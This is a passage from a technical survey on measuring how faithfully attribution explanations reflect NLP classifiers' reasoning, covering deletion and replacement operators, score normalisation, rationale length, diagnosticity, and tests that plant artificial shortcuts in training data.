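
With deletion, attention does slightly better than gradients on e-SNLI. With replacement, attention does worse than random selection, while the gradient result barely changes. An evaluator who tested only deletion would have recommended attention, which is the wrong choice for anyone whose conclusions must hold under both removal methods.

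On IMDB's long reviews, attention had a higher win rate under replacement than under deletion, so replacement isn't simply the stricter operator. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review degrades it severely, while replacement preserves its length. However, the borrowed words can carry evidence themselves. An audit found suspect words in 3.7 per cent of 490 filled-in texts. The win rate on those texts differed from the rest by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The list of excluded words also contained no topic words for AG News, a topic classification task.

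They advise readers to treat the two win rates as "informative bounds" when the operators disagree. That is too generous, because both operators could err in the same direction, and an undamaged measurement would then fall outside the range between the two rates.

Masking did badly here too. On 100 sentences from SST-2, the same attention explanations of GPT-2 had a win rate somewhat better than chance (59.8 per cent) when tokens were deleted, but far worse than chance (12.9 per cent) when tokens were replaced with the unknown-word symbol.

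### Removing part of each token

All these operators treat a token as either present or absent. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove part of every token instead, in proportion to its importance score. A token enters the network as an embedding, a long list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_i$. Their operator sets a random selection of these numbers to zero:

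$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of ones and zeros, each a one with probability $q_i$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The probability $q_i$ is the token's importance score $a_i$ for sufficiency and $1 - a_i$ for comprehensiveness. If "brilliant" has a score of .8, the sufficiency test keeps about 80 per cent of the word's numbers and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 20 per cent.

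With partial removal, the evaluator no longer has to choose a rationale length, and the exact scores affect the result. Two methods that both pick "brilliant" and "wonderful" get the same result under ordinary removal, even if one scores the words equally and the other puts nearly all the weight on one of them. Partial removal can distinguish these methods, but it adds the assumption that an importance score can serve as a probability, and most methods do not produce scores with that meaning.

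Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and ordinary versions by diagnosticity, which here is how often a test scores a real method's explanation above a random one. Partial removal raised average diagnosticity from .394 to .529 for comprehensiveness and from .349 to .462 for sufficiency, with higher values in 16 of 18 comparisons. A coin toss would get .5, so even the higher averages are close to chance. Ties may partly explain the low values, because both versions set negative drops to zero, which can create ties, and the formula doesn't count ties as successes.

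#### When larger scores keep more text

In the sufficiency test, partial removal also tends to favor methods that assign larger importance scores, even if they are no more faithful. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the average importance score sets the expected share of the text that the test keeps. A method with larger scores keeps more text, which usually makes the model more likely to repeat its prediction.

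The effect is easy to calculate for the invented review. Huang and Chan describe a version that keeps or zeroes whole tokens, so the probabilities in the review's table apply if we treat a zeroed token as removed. We can compare a sensible method that gives .50 to each word of praise and 0 to the others with a useless one that gives every word .75. Lower sufficiency is better.

| Scores for "brilliant", "wonderful", "cast", "slow" | Expected number of words kept | Expected sufficiency |
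|---|---|---|
| .50, .50, 0, 0 | 1 | .135 |
| .75, .75, .75, .75 | 3 | .055 |
| .25, .25, .25, .25 | 1 | .326 |

The useless method scores better than the sensible one because it keeps three words instead of one. In the last row, where both keep the same expected amount, the useless method scores clearly worse.

This is how Huang and Chan's correction works. They choose a target share $\pi$ and raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text so that

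$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Lowering the useless method's average from .75 to .25 requires an $\alpha$ of about 4.8. The sensible method already averages .25, so its $\alpha$ is 1. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from .05 to .95 and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score. For comprehensiveness, $\pi$ sets the expected share removed.

The bias is large in real data. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an expected 80 words, compared with 18 to 21 for the gradient methods and 8 for a perturbation method called Value Zeroing. On Huang and Chan's sufficiency scale, where higher is better, random scores ranked second of eight at .132. The gradient methods got between .086 and .089, and Value Zeroing came last at .032. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first at .138 and kept 62 words.

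After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models in the study, as they should. But on corrected comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods with one model and two with the other. Matching the amount of text also doesn't solve the original problem, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from natural input.

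Raising the scores to a power also changes the explanation being tested. It keeps the tokens in the same order but alters the spacing between their scores, which partial removal was supposed to take into account. Scores of zero stay at zero under any positive power, so the sensible method in the example could never keep more than half the review, whatever the target.

### Changing the model instead of the text

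Another approach is to make reduced texts familiar to the model. The best-known version is Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the top-ranked tokens from the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much worse it performs. A large drop in performance suggests that the explanation method found the important tokens.

The new model was trained on incomplete texts, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But because it is a different model, its accuracy doesn't show what the original relied on. If the evaluator removes "brilliant" from every review, the new model can learn to depend on "wonderful" and lose no accuracy, even if the original used "brilliant". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) add in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that repeated training takes a lot of computation and that the procedure leaks the correct label.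 For example, if a method removes different kinds of words from positive and negative texts, the new model can learn from what is missing. A later version of ROAR by Madsen and others recalculates the importance scores after each removal to deal with redundant words, but it still requires retraining. Hase and colleagues object that ROAR can only assess a large set of explanations together, so it can't test the explanation of one decision.

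Both teams prefer to train the model once, before testing, on both complete texts and texts with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training text that has the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. Madsen and colleagues mask tokens in half of the examples in each training batch, at rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 per cent, and leave the other half intact. The evaluator can then test individual explanations of the same model that people will use.

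The loss in performance is small. Hase and colleagues' models lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets, while their accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between operators almost disappeared. Madsen and colleagues found no general loss with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, but training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed on two artificial question-answering tasks.

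Madsen and colleagues also checked the result with a statistical test that compares a model's internal activity on a masked text with its activity on masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, because the test can only detect unfamiliar inputs.

This training changes the scores greatly. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues compared eight ways of finding a sufficient rationale. The table shows sufficiency scores for three of them, in percentage points (lower is better). Anchors looks for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, and random search tries many random sets and keeps the best.

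| Method | Ordinary training | Training with reduced texts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |

With ordinary training, random search found fragments that made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs often push a model's confidence close to 0 or 1, so a search can easily find a fragment with the desired effect. Training on reduced texts made such fragments harder to find. It also made LIME and Anchors swap places in the ranking of eight methods, with LIME rising from seventh to fourth.

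The main limit of this approach is that the two columns come from different models, so some of the change may reflect a difference in what the models rely on. The approach suits a developer who can train the model this way and then deploy it, but an auditor can't use it to check whether an explanation of an existing model is faithful, because the extra training may alter the behaviour in question. Basu and Chakraborty make the same objection to F-Fidelity, another method that fine-tunes the model before testing it. Madsen and colleagues' version also requires a model that has already had some exposure to masks, and they leave extending it to left-to-right models for future work.

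### Running more than one operator

No operator removes evidence without making some assumption about the model or the replacement. An evaluator can still find out whether a conclusion depends on that assumption:

1. Fix the explanations first. Every operator should receive the same rationales or rankings, so that only the method of removal varies.
2. Choose at least two operators that damage the text in different ways. Deletion and replacement text are a reasonable pair for a left-to-right language model. For a BERT-type classifier, masks or zeroed attention can take the place of deletion. Two symbols that the model has never seen are effectively one operator.
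3. Check which operator each explanation method used to produce its scores. A method that deletes words may have an advantage in a test that deletes words, so at least one operator should differ from it.
4. Score random rationales of the same length under each operator. With partial removal, match the expected amount of retained text as well.
5. Rank the explanation methods separately under each operator, and report both rankings along with each method's margin over random selection. Averaging the operators first would hide a disagreement.

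If the ranking of methods is the same under both removal operators, the choice of operator probably did not produce it, though two operators can share a flaw. If the ranking changes, evaluators should report which methods swapped places and name no overall winner. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, they would report that gradients beat random selection under both operators, and that attention did so only with deletion.

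## Making scores comparable across models, datasets and rationale lengths

Even with the removal operator fixed, a comprehensiveness of .20 can be a good score or a poor one. In the running example it belongs to {B, C}, "wonderful cast", whose removal lowers the probability of "positive" from .90 to .70. Across the six possible two-word rationales, comprehensiveness runs from −.05 for {C, D} to .60 for {A, B}. On a scale where the worst pair gets 0 and the best gets 1, {B, C} gets

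$$\frac{.20 - (-.05)}{.60 - (-.05)} = \frac{.25}{.65} \approx .38.$$

That makes it the second-best pair, but far behind the best. A random pair averages .30 on the same scale, so .38 is only slightly better than chance.

With another classifier, .20 might be the highest score any pair of words could get. The range of possible scores depends on the model's confidence in the full text, its output on an empty text, how much the words duplicate one another and how many words the rationale contains. None of these factors shows whether the explanation picked the right words.

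### Rescaling against the empty text

Carton and colleagues correct for the model's output on an empty text. They first reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, and count negative drops as zero, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - \max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j),$$

$$\text{Comp}(r) = \max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j).$$

They then calculate the "null difference", the fall in probability when the model gets no words at all:

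$$N = \max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j).$$

The normalised scores are

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{\text{Comp}(r)}{N}.$$

Since $1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)$ equals $N$, normalised sufficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the sufficiency drop to $N$. Both formulas therefore express a drop as a share of the null difference. Carton and colleagues clip results to the range 0 to 1.

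For the invented review, $N$ = .90 − .40 = .50. The raw sufficiency scores in the table follow ERASER's definition, where lower is better.

| Rationale | Raw comprehensiveness | Normalised | Raw sufficiency | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant wonderful cast" | .75 | 1.00 | −.07 | 1.00 |
| "brilliant wonderful" | .60 | 1.00 | −.05 | 1.00 |
| "wonderful cast" | .20 | .40 | −.03 | 1.00 |
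| "cast" | .08 | .16 | .45 | .10 |
| "brilliant" | .02 | .04 | .05 | .90 |
| "slow" | −.07 | .00 | .75 | .00 |

Without clipping, the top two rows would have scored 1.50 and 1.20 in comprehensiveness, so clipping hides a real difference between the two rationales. The normalisation assumes that removing a rationale won't lower the predicted class's probability much more than removing the whole text does. That assumption fails here because the leftover word "slow" is evidence for the other class, which makes "positive" less probable than it is for an empty text.

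Normalisation is less reliable when the null difference is small. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of .70 for "cast slow" and .60 for an empty text, so $N$ is only .10. Removing "slow" lowers the probability by .15, which exceeds $N$, so the normalised score is capped at 1. A drop of .05 would have given a score of .50. If the model is at least as confident on the empty text as on the full one, $N$ is 0 and the normalised scores are undefined.

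### Human rationales after rescaling

With these measures, Carton and colleagues tested human rationales on four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, yet on five of the six datasets the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. Comparing models by raw sufficiency would therefore have favoured the weaker classifiers. Comprehensiveness was higher for the strong models, between about .3 and .5 for RoBERTa. Film reviews had the second-highest value, even though their annotators were not told to mark all the evidence.

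Normalisation changed some of the comparisons between classes. In the Wikipedia comments, annotators marked personal attacks, so they highlighted less than 5 per cent of the words in harmless comments on average. These near-empty rationales had better raw sufficiency than those for attacks, because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" when it gets no text. After normalisation, they were barely more informative than an empty text. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, rationales for refuted claims had seemed more comprehensive than those for supported claims. That gap largely disappeared after normalisation, which suggests it came from the model's default prediction. Similar gaps on film reviews and MultiRC remained, so the default prediction can't explain those.

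A human rationale can score low because it leaves out needed evidence or because the model hasn't learned to use the evidence it contains. In one FEVER example, the claim gives the year of an album's release, and the annotator marked evidence for the date but not the album's title. The marked words had a sufficiency of .005 on a scale where 1 is best. In an e-SNLI example, the annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other. These words explain the contradiction between the sentences, but their sufficiency was .002. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned the expected rule.

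Human rationales are therefore useful as a further point of comparison alongside random rationales, but not as a target or ceiling for faithfulness scores. A method could reproduce them perfectly and score badly, and one that outscored them might simply have found words that people overlook.

Similar sufficiency scores can accompany opposite changes in accuracy. Human rationales scored about .85 on both MultiRC and SST. When RoBERTa received only the marked text, its accuracy fell on SST but rose on MultiRC, even though it was less confident in its original MultiRC predictions.

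### Finding the best and worst possible order

The null difference does not reflect how a model combines words. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses four toy models to show why this matters. Each reads four features and outputs 1 when all are present and 0 when none are. They all have a null difference of 1, so Carton and colleagues' correction would leave their scores unchanged.

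Edin and colleagues remove all the features one at a time and average the drop over the steps to get the AOPC. They start with the highest-ranked feature for comprehensiveness and the lowest-ranked one for sufficiency, so sufficiency is the AOPC of the reversed ranking. The highest AOPC over all possible orders is the best possible comprehensiveness score, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency score.

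| How the model forms its output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds .2, .3, .1 and .4 for the four features | .50 | .75 |
| Adds 0, .1, .7 and .2 | .35 | .90 |
| Adds .7 if either of the first two is present and .3 if either of the last two is | .325 | .60 |
| Adds .7 only if both of the first two are present and .3 only if both of the last two are | .65 | .925 |

In the top two models, the true importance of each feature is its weight, so a perfect explanation exists. That explanation has a comprehensiveness of .75 for one model and .90 for the other, and the scores differ only because the second model concentrates its weight on a single feature. The third model has redundant features, like the two words of praise in the running example, and even the best ranking can't score above .60.

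Normalised AOPC places each score between the two limits for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}.$$

This follows the paper's algorithm; the printed equation has the upper limit in the numerator, evidently by mistake. For the invented review, the results are:

| Ranking | AOPC | Normalised |
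|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | .473 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D | .468 | .99 |
| C, B, A, D | .383 | .76 |
| Average of all 24 | .247 | .39 |
| D, C, B, A | .108 | .01 |
| D, C, A, B | .105 | .00 |

A normalised score of 0 means the worst possible ranking. A random ranking scores .39 here and will score differently on other texts, so normalised scores still need a random baseline. Constants cancel in the normalisation, so dividing by six instead of five, or adding a term that is the same for every ranking, doesn't change the normalised score as long as the limits use the same formula.

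#### What the search costs

The exact method tries all $N!$ orders of $N$ tokens. Twelve tokens have about 479 million orders but produce only 4,096 different texts, so storing the model's output for each text would save most of the computation. Edin and colleagues used exact search only on texts of up to twelve tokens.

For longer texts they use beam search, which builds the orders step by step:

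1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend it with every possible next token and add up the drops so far.
3. Keep the $B$ partial orders with the largest totals and discard the others.
4. Extend each of these with every remaining token, and repeat until the orders are complete.
5. Run the search again, keeping the smallest totals, to find the lower limit.

A narrow beam can miss the true limit. With $B = 1$ in the running example, the search for the upper limit starts with "cast", the word with the largest single drop, and ends with the order C, B, A, D. The resulting upper limit of .383 is too low, so the ranking A, B, C, D gets an impossible normalised score of 1.31. With $B = 2$, the search also keeps "wonderful" as a starting point and finds the true maximum.

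Edin and colleagues therefore double the beam size until the limits stay stable twice in a row. A beam of five was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG News needed 1,000, even though its texts are fairly short. They suspect, but haven't tested, that several words must be removed together in AG News before the prediction changes.

The number of model runs grows with $B \cdot N^2$. With a beam of five and a BERT model, a 100-token text took about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. The limits don't depend on the explanation, so an evaluator can reuse them for every method tested on the same model and text.

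### What changes when models are compared

Edin and colleagues applied eight explanation methods to twelve language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around .3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around .8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of .25 is close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

The next table gives the Kendall correlation between rankings by ordinary and normalised AOPC. A value of 1 means normalisation did not change the order.

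| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | .87 | .47 | .97 | .97 |
| SST-2 | .89 | .43 | .90 | .92 |
| IMDB | .93 | .72 | .99 | .97 |
| SNLI | .71 | 1.00 | .81 | .86 |
| AG News | .25 | .67 | .90 | .83 |

Except for sufficiency on SNLI, normalisation mostly reordered the models and left the methods close to their original order. For a single text and model, it cannot change the order of the methods, because all the methods share the same limits. It can still change the order when scores are averaged over many texts, because texts with a narrow range count for more after rescaling. Edin and colleagues conclude that comparing methods on one model does not require normalisation, but caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

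They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare raw AOPC scores across models, including *Enjoy the Salience* and Hase and colleagues' study of out-of-distribution inputs. The conclusions of such studies may still be right, but the raw scores alone don't support them.

Tokens-to-flip has a similar problem. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced tokens with the unknown-word symbol, most important first, until the prediction flipped. They then subtracted the average fraction replaced from 1, so higher scores are better. They used the same explanation method, integrated gradients, on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100.

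| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments: F1 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Toxic comments: flip score | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Toxic comments: predictions that never flipped | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| SST-2: F1 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| SST-2: flip score | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| SST-2: predictions that never flipped | 35.0 | 35.5 |

About 91 per cent of the comments in the first dataset are not toxic, and masking words is unlikely to make them toxic. RoBERTa arguably behaves better by not changing its prediction, yet it got the lower score. An earlier study had taken such scores as a sign that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues reject that interpretation and advise against using these measures to compare models at all.

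Edin and colleagues are more optimistic and think normalisation makes the comparison valid. It corrects for differences in range but not for a badly chosen removal operator, because both limits come from the model's outputs on masked texts. If masking makes one model's outputs erratic, its limits will reflect that, and the search will select the masking orders that produce the most extreme outputs.

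Scores can also differ between models after normalisation. With DecompX, the best explanation method in the study, normalised comprehensiveness on Yelp was .75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and .44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as words contributing independently, fit RoBERTa less well. If so, current methods explain this RoBERTa model poorly, and better ones might close the gap.

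A simpler adjustment is to divide each score by the random baseline for the same model. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) does this after applying Carton and colleagues' normalisation and averaging over rationale lengths of 10, 20 and 50 per cent. A ratio above 1 is better than random. But ratios become unstable when the baseline is near zero. In the ERASER results from DeYoung and colleagues, LIME's comprehensiveness was 6.2 times the random score on FEVER and 5.4 times on e-SNLI, but the absolute margin was twice as large on e-SNLI (.356 against .178). On BoolQ the random score rounds to .000, so the published figures give no usable ratio. Reporting both the score and its random baseline is safer than reporting only their ratio.

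### Probabilities or log-odds

How much a given fall in probability matters can also depend on where it starts. Log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, stretch the probability scale near 0 and 1. A fall of .20 in probability is a fall in log-odds of 0.81 starting from .60, 1.35 from .90 and 3.27 from .99.

The choice of scale can determine which method scores better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares KernelSHAP, which works with probabilities, with S1-SHAP, a variant that works with log-odds. Across four models, S1-SHAP was significantly better when the evaluators measured the fall in log-odds (p = .004 after correction for multiple tests), but the two methods did not differ significantly when they measured the fall in probability (p = .606). An advantage on only one scale may arise because the method and the test use the same formula.

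### Longer rationales usually score better

Longer rationales tend to score better on both tests, as *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes. Removing more words takes away more evidence, and keeping more words makes the input more like the full text. This happens even when the words are chosen at random. In the running example, three random words have an average comprehensiveness of .32, higher than that of every two-word rationale except "brilliant wonderful".

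Zhao and Aletras found the same upward trend in normalised scores on four datasets. But the tests generally became worse at distinguishing real explanations from random ones as rationales grew longer, because a long random selection is likely to contain the important words too. On MultiRC, for example, 30 per cent rationales scored higher than 20 per cent ones, but the tests distinguished them less well from random selections. Zhao and Aletras conclude that it is hard to define an optimal length.

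Comparisons therefore need rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues' dataset-specific $k$ equalizes length between methods tested on the same dataset, but not between datasets. When highlighted items differ in size, rationales need to be matched by number of tokens rather than number of items. Sun compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, and gave every method as many distinct tokens as the top-ranked span pairs contained in each text. At equal length, single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons, and span pairs had the best sufficiency in 7 of 12. The random baseline is a less exact control because it matched only the average length over the dataset, not the length for each text.

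A fixed percentage can still be too long for one text and too short for another. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, set an upper limit of 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the dataset, and try every length up to that limit. They keep the length at which removing the rationale changes the model's output most. Suppose a method ranks "cast" first and "slow" second. If removing "cast" lowers the probability by .08 but removing both words raises it by .05, the procedure keeps only "cast". This makes rationales shorter, but it also selects them by nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures, which gives them an advantage on that test.

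Text length matters too when AOPC covers every removal. Suppose three words contribute equally to a prediction, the others contribute nothing, and removing all three lowers the probability from 1 to 0. In a ten-word text, a perfect ranking has a comprehensiveness of .90 and a sufficiency of .20. In a 100-word text, it has .99 and .02, because almost all the steps remove words that don't matter.

#### Checking for padding

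Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness directly penalises unnecessary words in a rationale. To look for such words, Carton and colleagues drop a growing share of the rationale's tokens at random and record how fast the normalised versions of both scores fall. They call the results "fidelity curves".

If sufficiency and comprehensiveness both fall slowly, many of the tokens are probably irrelevant. When words are redundant, as in "brilliant wonderful", sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness falls quickly. The reverse happens when words depend on each other, as in "not bad". Carton and colleagues found mostly redundancy in human rationales for film reviews, SST and Wikipedia comments, and more dependence between words in those for e-SNLI and MultiRC.

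### What to report with a score

Other researchers can compare a published score with their own only if the report states how the evaluator produced it:

- The direction of each score, and whether the evaluator reversed, clipped or normalised it. A sufficiency of .05 is excellent under ERASER's definition and terrible under Carton and colleagues'.
- The scale, probability or log-odds, and the model's average output for the original class on full and empty texts.
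- The rationale lengths or bins, the divisor, and the treatment of rounding and repeated rationales. Average text length belongs here as well.
- The removal operator, including the exact symbol or the source of any replacement text. Basu and Chakraborty's results for Llama-3.2 show that this choice alone can reverse a ranking.
- The score of random rationales of the same length, with the same model and operator, and the number of random draws.
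- For normalised AOPC, the search method, the beam size and evidence that the limits were stable.
- For tokens-to-flip, the share of predictions that never flipped, by original class, and how the average treats them.
- Uncertainty. When two methods explain the same texts, the useful figure is a confidence interval for the difference between them on each text. A claim about a type of model also needs several training runs, because Carton and colleagues saw both scores continue to fluctuate during training after accuracy had settled.

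A usable report for "wonderful cast" would give a comprehensiveness of .20 (higher is better), measured as the fall in the probability of "positive" from .90 when these two of the text's four words are deleted. It would also include the value for the empty text (.40), the average for random pairs of words (.15) and the possible range (−.05 to .60). We can't estimate from a single text how much the score would vary across reviews.

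## Checking whether a test can tell a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one

A score can fail to measure faithfulness even when its operator, lengths and random baseline are fully reported. Checking the test requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful, but nobody can look up the true reasons for a large model's output. Researchers have instead presumed that random explanations are bad, planted shortcuts in the training data so that they know which words a model uses, and edited facts inside a model so that they know the reasons for its output have changed.

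### Real explanations against random ones

Chan and colleagues had seen two tests rank the same explanations in nearly opposite order, and wanted to know which to trust. They proposed to measure a test by its diagnosticity, the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. If $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that test $F$ scores $u$ better, then

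$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

The formula needs pairs whose true order is known. Chan and colleagues settled for pairs whose order is very likely:

1. Draw a text at random from the test set.
2. Draw one of six explanation methods at random and apply it to the model's prediction. The six are LIME, word omission, and two versions each of simple gradients and integrated gradients.
3. Make a second explanation by giving every token a random score between 0 and 1.
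4. Run the test on both explanations, and count a success if the real method's explanation scores strictly better.

The share of successes estimates diagnosticity. In the four-token review, we can take A, B, C, D ("brilliant wonderful cast slow") as the real method's ranking and compare it with all 24 possible orders. We average comprehensiveness and sufficiency over one, two and three tokens.

| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses | Diagnosticity |
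|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 22 | 1 | 1 | 92% |
| Sufficiency | 22 | 1 | 1 | 92% |
| Tokens-to-flip | 20 | 4 | 0 | 83% |
| Leave-one-out (Kendall) | 9 | 6 | 9 | 38% |
| Flip after one token | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0% |

Tokens-to-flip never ranks a random order above the order A, B, C, D, while comprehensiveness does so once. Tokens-to-flip still has a lower diagnosticity because it produces more ties, which count as failures.

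Chan and colleagues drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). They compared six tests. One, monotonicity, adds tokens from the least to the most important and correlates the importance scores with the probability after each addition. They describe another in words as removing more and more tokens, but their formula removes each token on its own and takes Pearson's correlation, so it is a version of leave-one-out. The table gives diagnosticity as a percentage and the average number of model runs on altered texts.

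| Test | SST, BERT | IMDB, BERT | AG News, BERT | BERT average | CNN average | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |
| Tokens-to-flip (fraction) | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Leave-one-out (Pearson) | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
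| Flip after one token | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

With 8,000 pairs, sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so comprehensiveness has a real but small lead over sufficiency on BERT. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's representation of each token depends on all the others, so removing the important tokens disturbs the representations of the rest. On the CNN, the two tests are nearly equal on average, and which one does better depends on the dataset.

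The tests differ far more in how many model runs they need than in diagnosticity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency take five runs regardless of text length, while tokens-to-flip took 9.3 on SST's short sentences and 78.7 on IMDB's reviews. Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because no other test matched them on both diagnosticity and number of runs. They would compare diagnosticity first and use the number of runs only to choose between tests with acceptable diagnosticity.

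### What ties do to the figure

In most pairs, neither explanation's top token flips the prediction, so the one-token test gives both the same score. These ties are why its diagnosticity is only 8.1 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The test does not usually rank the random explanation first.

Flip rates reported by Zhou and Shah (2022) in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* show how much the treatment of ties can change diagnosticity. On SST sentences with a RoBERTa classifier, removing the top token flipped 25.5 per cent of predictions when LIME chose it and 3.4 per cent when it was chosen at random. Assuming the two flips are independent, only LIME's token flips the prediction in 24.6 per cent of texts, only the random token does in 2.5 per cent, and the remaining 73 per cent are ties. Diagnosticity is then 25 per cent if only strict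 wins count, 61 per cent if ties get half credit, and 91 per cent if ties are left out.

The one-token test is rarely wrong, but it usually gives no result for a single text. It works better when averaged over a dataset, where flip rates of 25.5 per cent for LIME and 3.4 per cent for random selection clearly separate the two. Diagnosticity measures how well a test judges one explanation at a time, so it can undervalue a test used only to compare averages.

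The rule for ties also makes diagnosticities from different studies hard to compare. It may partly explain why Zhao and Aletras's .394 for ordinary comprehensiveness is about half the figure here.

### Why beating random explanations is a weak requirement

The method assumes that a real explanation is nearly always more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ for every pair, the measured diagnosticity is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. But nobody knows $\varepsilon$, and it may be large for some methods and models. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that removing tokens in order of input times gradient flipped predictions on SST hardly sooner than removing them in random order. If one real explanation in five were worse than its random partner, a perfect test would have a measured diagnosticity of 80 per cent.

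Some of the methods also resemble the tests. The leave-one-out test uses word omission as its standard, so word omission is guaranteed to win its pairs, which should be about a sixth of the total. Without those pairs, BERT's 66.9 per cent falls to about 60 per cent, so the test distinguished the other five methods from random scores only a little better than chance.

Evaluators usually want to choose between two real methods, which is harder than telling a faithful rationale from a random one. Even a correct diagnosticity measures only the easier task. On comprehensiveness, the ranking A, B, C, D scores higher than 22 of the 24 possible orders, and C, B, A, D scores higher than 19. Both are clearly better than random, but that does not show whether the test is right to put the first above the second.

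An explanation can beat random selection even if we learn nothing about the model from it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built one from word counts. They took only the predicted label from a film-review classifier, then selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The explanation passed EVAL-X, a test meant to expose explanations that merely encode the label. In this test, a separate network, trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the selected words alone. With ten words, that network was right for 83.7 per cent of reviews, and with 100 words for 92.4 per cent, against 92.5 per cent for the classifier on full reviews.

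A list of typical words would probably beat random selection on the four tests too, because a working sentiment classifier relies on words like "brilliant". But the list could not show that a classifier had learned to treat "Iran" as a sign of negative sentiment, because it would give the same explanation whether or not the classifier had learned this.

### Planting a shortcut

A stricter check needs a model whose reasons are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by training classifiers on data with an artificial shortcut. The design imitates a real failure, in which sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB learned to ignore most of a review that contained a phrase like "3 out of 10". The procedure is:

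1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the data, and a rule that links them to the labels. In the simplest rule, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. In harder rules, a token counts only if a second one is present, or the order of two tokens decides.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule. The enlarged training set is 20 per cent bigger, so one text in six contains the shortcut.
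3. Train one model on the enlarged set and another on the original data.
4. Run both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.

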